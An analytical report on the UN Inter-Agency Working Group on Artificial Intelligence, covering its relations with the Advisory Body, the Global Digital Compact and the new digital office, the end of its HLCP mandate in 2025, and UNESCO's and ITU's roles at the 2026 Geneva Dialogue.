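The working group's leaders claimed considerable influence when HLCP met in Madrid in October 2024. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-eighth session* (2024), Lamanauskas and a UNESCO representative speaking for Ramos said the group's work had been "crucial in shaping" the Advisory Body's discussions. The report also records a narrower claim by Ramos herself, that the Advisory Body's final report had "rich references" to UN instruments based on the white paper's analysis.

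The narrower claim is plausible. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted 27 UN-related instruments that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and another 29 documents specifically on AI, none of them binding. The total of 56 is close to the white paper's "over 50", and the white paper's annex also sorts instruments by whether they are binding and whether they are specifically about AI. The Advisory Body had received the agencies' findings and would have had little reason to repeat the survey, though the similar numbers do not prove that one group copied the other.

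The broader claim has less support. The Advisory Body had set out its principles by December 2023, the month it received the preliminary findings, and it kept them in the final report. One principle already called for governance to be "networked", so the white paper was probably not the source of that idea. The experts also had a great deal of other material, from more than 250 written submissions and 18 sessions on particular subjects with over 500 participants.

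The two groups also drew different conclusions from similar evidence. The working group regarded the many UN instruments as a strong foundation. The Advisory Body agreed that they showed the UN was responding and could be useful with "proper orchestration". But it described the response as ad hoc and lacking an overarching strategy, which invited overlap between agencies. It concluded that no UN entity dealt with AI governance comprehensively, because each had a specific mandate. The white paper may therefore have supplied some of the evidence for an office it did not propose.

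The final report was fairly favourable to UNESCO. The Advisory Body found that no AI governance initiative was truly global, except the UNESCO Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions. It called the readiness assessment a "key tool" and listed UNESCO among the agencies that could support the scientific panel. These passages recognise UNESCO's expertise in ethics but do not give it a leading role in coordination. The executive summary, which sets out all seven recommendations, does not mention the working group.

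### Overlap and rivalry

The Advisory Body's criticism of overlap is the most detailed assessment of the UN's arrangements by people outside the agencies. The experts were not entirely detached, since the Secretary-General had appointed them and they recommended an office that would report to him. Global Partners Digital, which had closely supported the Advisory Body's members, called AI governance a "fractured ecosystem" in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) and said it had welcomed the experts' work as a possible opening for the UN to lead in coordinating the field. It was concerned more about fragmentation across the whole field than about competition between UN bodies.

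The agencies answered that different fields need different expertise and that the working group already coordinated their work. Ramos told HLCP in March 2024 that the white paper, to which many entities had contributed, demonstrated the group's value in coordination. The paper shows that the group could collect information and agree on a common text, but not that it could prevent overlap. Like the group, the proposed AI office would have had no power over the specialised agencies, but it would have had permanent staff and direct access to the Secretary-General.

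Some organisations that the Advisory Body consulted went further and asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". Other feedback was that monitoring and enforcement would first require treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for institutions with such powers. The published records of HLCP's two 2024 sessions show two different answers to who should coordinate the UN's work on AI, but no open dispute between the agencies and the Secretariat. Governments were about to choose between the two answers.

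## The Global Digital Compact and the end of the group's mandate

Governments gave the UN Secretariat shared responsibility for coordination. On 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its final report, the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future. One of its annexes, the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), contains decisions on AI and a request for a new office to coordinate the UN's digital work. A little over a year later, HLCP ended the working group's mandate.

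### What the Compact says

The Compact is a political agreement on digital policy in general and is not legally binding. On AI, governments decided to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel and start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They left most details, including the panel's size and the Dialogue's timetable, to later negotiations.

In paragraph 72, which the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10* reproduces, governments recognised that the UN system needed stronger coordination on digital matters and asked the Secretary-General to propose an office for it. The office would absorb the activities and resources of his Envoy on Technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, and its purpose was "to facilitate system-wide coordination, working closely with existing mechanisms". The working group was one such mechanism, so UNESCO and ITU could read the paragraph as a reason to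 keep it. But the paragraph does not name the group or promise that any mechanism will continue.

### Twelve more months

In March 2024, HLCP asked the working group to propose ways to improve the UN's coordination on AI. Ramos and Lamanauskas presented the proposal in Madrid that October, two weeks after the Compact was adopted. Inger Andersen, the committee's chair, reminded members that implementing the Compact was beyond HLCP's remit and that work on it had already begun under the Secretary-General's leadership. The committee could therefore decide its own group's next steps, but not how the new office would work.

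Ramos argued that agencies needed to coordinate as much after the Compact as before it, and pointed to its wording on existing mechanisms. Lamanauskas described the proposal as transitional, covering only 12 months. It included more joint work on capacity-building, the toolbox the white paper had recommended, and common categories for classifying UN guidance on AI. ITU and UNESCO promised dedicated resources and invited other agencies to add to them.

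Members supported the group but asked how it would relate to the proposed office, according to the UN Chief Executives Board. They also wanted a shorter list of activities that the group could finish within a year. Some suggested that it concentrate on policy coherence and leave operational work and engagement with governments to other forums. But many members named capacity-building for developing countries as a priority, which is largely operational and involves governments. The committee did not resolve this tension. It supported extending the group by 12 months and asked for a revised proposal, which it approved in March 2025 after two rounds of consultation.

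### The digital office and the Secretary-General's advice

The General Assembly agreed to the new office on 24 December 2024. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (the digital office) replaced the Envoy's office on 1 January 2025, according to UN ODET's *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025). It has five functions, which eTrade for all's *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* lists:

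- to act as the UN's advocate and contact point for digital cooperation;
- to help governments and others discuss policy on new technologies;
- to advise senior UN leaders on technology trends;
- to strengthen coordination across the UN system;
- to support the implementation of the Compact.

The fourth function overlaps with the working group's purpose, but the office covers all digital technology. Guterres asked for only about $3.3 million to carry out the entire Compact in 2025, according to the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). However, the office inherited the staff and budget of the Envoy's office and had a mandate from the General Assembly.

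Guterres, who chairs the CEB, gave his view of the working group while its members were still revising their proposal, and Andersen reported his view to HLCP in April 2025. Since the Compact had led to new mechanisms, Guterres thought it logical to work through them, and he noted that HLCP's group was temporary and dealt with internal matters. He also thanked ITU and UNESCO for their work, particularly on ethics and capacity-building. The CEB's record of the session calls his view "advice" and, later in the same paragraph, "instructions". Andersen treated it as an instruction and told members that the mandate would not continue beyond autumn 2025.

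The new mechanisms he had in mind were the digital office and the Working Group on Digital Technologies, a separate inter-agency body for carrying out the Pact. ITU and the digital office co-chair the working group, which has five subgroups. ITU, UNESCO and the digital office lead the one on AI. UNESCO therefore lost more than ITU in the change, because both help lead the AI subgroup but only ITU also co-chairs the working group.

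The decision also had an ordinary administrative reason, since HLCP's working groups are temporary by design. In October 2024 the committee had closed its groups on data governance and on future generations after they finished their tasks. The AI group had run for a long time by the committee's standards.

### The AI Resource Hub

The main product of the extra 12 months was the United Nations AI Resource Hub, a public website for searching the UN's AI projects. The UN Development Programme, ITU and UNESCO developed it from ITU's annual survey of UN activities on AI. ITU hosts it on the AI for Good platform, and the working group's members supply information for it. All entries follow a common classification, so users can compare projects from different agencies.

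The Hub held more than 700 initiatives from over 50 UN entities when ITU and UNESCO presented it to HLCP in October 2025. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214* still gave the number as over 700 in December 2025, the month ITU planned to launch the Hub. By the end of March 2026 the total was over 800, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). Some of the increase may come from better record-keeping, since ITU had just inventoried more than 100 of its own AI activities and said this had improved the Hub's quality.

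The Hub is meant to help agencies find partners and avoid duplicating one another's work. An agency planning a tool to detect crop disease, for example, could check whether another already has one. The Hub is useful, but it is much less than the working group had proposed in 2024, and it depends on agencies consulting it before they build.

### General Assembly resolution 79/325

While the group was finishing the Hub, governments settled the details of the panel and the Dialogue. The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both bodies to non-military AI.

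The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They must also disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that it can describe a risk and the strength of the evidence for it but cannot tell governments which laws to pass.

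The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, where governments discuss AI governance with companies, researchers and civil society. The Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a year. The subjects include safety, human rights, open-source AI and the gap between rich and poor countries. They also include AI's ethical, cultural and linguistic implications, which fall within UNESCO's field. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules, and it usually ends with a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, must also seek agreement among governments on priorities for AI governance.

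In paragraph 10, the General Assembly asks the Secretary-General to arrange support for both bodies by drawing on capacities across the UN system, "including those of the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence". Governments had named the group as a source of help less than six weeks before HLCP was due to close it. The paragraph did not require the group to continue, and it provided no money, since the support had to come from "existing resources and mandates". But UNESCO and ITU could now argue that the General Assembly expected the group's help. ITU has repeatedly cited the paragraph in its accounts of the group.

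### The end of the mandate under HLCP

HLCP met in Vienna on 2 and 3 October 2025. Diene Keita, head of the UN Population Fund, chaired the session in Andersen's absence. Lamanauskas presented the group's final report with Max Kendrick, AI coordinator and senior adviser in the office of UNESCO's Director-General. Kendrick's role linked Azoulay's office to the group more directly than that of Ramos, who had led a department, but it does not show what Azoulay herself decided.

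The two presenters proposed turning the group into a stand-alone body outside HLCP, with new terms of reference. Members strongly supported the idea, and many wanted to help set up the new body. They also asked that its work complement that of the digital office and other UN bodies. The formal decision, recorded in the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025), only took note of the final report and ended the group's mandate "under the Committee's remit", without creating a successor.

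Such a move was not unusual. At the same session, HLCP heard that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime would lead a new body on organised crime outside the committee. UNESCO already led a similar platform on culture.

### Who runs the group now

The UN Chief Executives Board lists the group with the dates 2020–2025 and says that HLCP concluded its mandate, while ITU says that the group "transitioned into a stable institutional coordination mechanism", with ITU and UNESCO as its joint secretariat. These accounts are compatible because the first describes the group's place under HLCP and the second describes the cooperation among its members. The *Annual overview report of the United Nations System Chief Executives Board* (2026) includes both points, stating that HLCP ended the mandate and that its members supported a move to an independent body.

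ITU and UNESCO therefore still convene the group, but it is less clear who it reports to. In Vienna they promised to consult members on its terms of reference and working methods. In its later accounts, ITU describes the secretariat and the group's tasks but names no parent body. The leadership is also a little ambiguous, since in March 2026 ITU was still calling the group "co-chaired" while describing the two agencies as its secretariat, a role that normally means serving a group rather than leading it.

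| Body | Who leads or supports it | Place in the UN system |
|---|---|---|
| Working group, 2020–2025 | UNESCO and ITU as co-leads | Reported to HLCP |
| Working group since October 2025 | ITU and UNESCO as joint secretariat | Stand-alone, with no parent body named |
| AI subgroup | ITU, UNESCO and the digital office | Part of the Working Group on Digital Technologies |
| Joint secretariat of the panel and Dialogue | ITU, UNESCO and the digital office, with the Secretary-General's Executive Office | Supports two bodies that the General Assembly created |

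These bodies overlap a great deal. By December 2025 the AI subgroup was holding regular joint meetings with the working group, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025). The joint meetings let the agencies agree on a position in one forum and pass it on through the other. They also suggest that the Secretary-General's plan to work through the new mechanisms added a layer without removing the old one.

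Officials drafted the UN principles and the white paper, which became common positions of the UN system after HLCP approved them and the CEB endorsed them. By leaving HLCP to stand alone, the group lost its place in that process and would probably need a sponsor to submit a new text. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of 51st Session* (2026), which summarizes the subjects HLCP covered in March 2026, does not mention AI.

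In return, the group gained more direct recognition from governments. ITU reports that General Assembly resolution 80/173, on the 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, tasks the group with mapping the UN's capacity-building work on AI. Membership has also grown despite the end of the HLCP mandate, from over 50 entities in ITU's December 2025 report to over 60 in March 2026.

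### The Geneva Dialogue

The joint secretariat began work on both new bodies in early 2026. ITU says it helped select the panel and used the working group to coordinate with other agencies. The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. They first met online on 3 March. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. In a preliminary report published about a week before the Dialogue, the panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

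The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, next to ITU's AI for Good summit. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN co-chaired it. ITU and UNESCO coordinated the secretariat for this session, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The preparations included consultations with governments, outside groups and, through the working group, UN agencies. ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin said in the agency's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that ITU was still using the group to mobilise expertise from across the UN.

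More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions. Governments were the only category of contributor to rank capacity-building first, while most other categories ranked safety first. This helps explain why ITU and UNESCO remained useful to governments. Both already run programmes that help countries with skills, standards and policy, whereas no UN agency has the power to test or restrict the most advanced AI systems.

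UNESCO's role in Geneva was more visible than its work in the HLCP group because the Dialogue was a public meeting of governments. But it was a supporting role, since the co-chairs, who were diplomats, chose the main topics and were responsible for writing the summary. The stated arrangement for coordinating the secretariat covers only the first session, so UNESCO may not have the same role in New York.

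### UNESCO after Azoulay

Khaled El-Enany, a former Egyptian minister of tourism and antiquities, succeeded Azoulay in November 2025. The co-leadership that began under Azoulay continued after she left, which suggests that it depended more on UNESCO's mandate and staff than on her personally. In his statement for the opening of the Dialogue, El-Enany said that AI must strengthen cultural and linguistic diversity rather than erode it. Azoulay had usually started with ethics and the need for common principles. One statement is little evidence of a change in policy, and both themes fall within UNESCO's mandate.

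El-Enany also inherited the departure of the United States, which announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026. Azoulay said that the organisation had prepared for this and that the US share of its budget had fallen to about 8 per cent. The financial loss is therefore serious but not crippling. The political effect on AI may be greater, because several of the most advanced AI companies are American and UNESCO will have no formal way to require their government to report on the UNESCO Recommendation. Still, the United States was not a member in 2021 either, and the other governments adopted the text without it.

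The UN system's money shortage has continued. FICSA's *51st Session of the High Level Committee on Management* reports a newer projection that the system's revenue will fall by about 21 per cent between 2024 and 2027. Its workforce had already shrunk by roughly 12 per cent between 2024 and 2025. This matters for the working group because neither HLCP nor the General Assembly gave it a budget, and it relies on staff whom agencies can spare. ITU has asked its governing council for more money for its AI work. If UNESCO cannot match ITU's resources, ITU could do most of the secretariat's work even if the two remain formally equal.

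The cuts have also made the UN's many coordinating bodies a target for reform. A report by Guterres for his UN80 reform programme refers to a review of global coordination bodies, and in October 2025 HLCP members offered to contribute to that review. The working group would be an obvious candidate for merger because it has no clear parent body and works beside a subgroup on the same subject, though its recognition by the General Assembly gives it some protection. Governments can also change the arrangements when they review the Compact at the Assembly's session beginning in September 2027, and may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.
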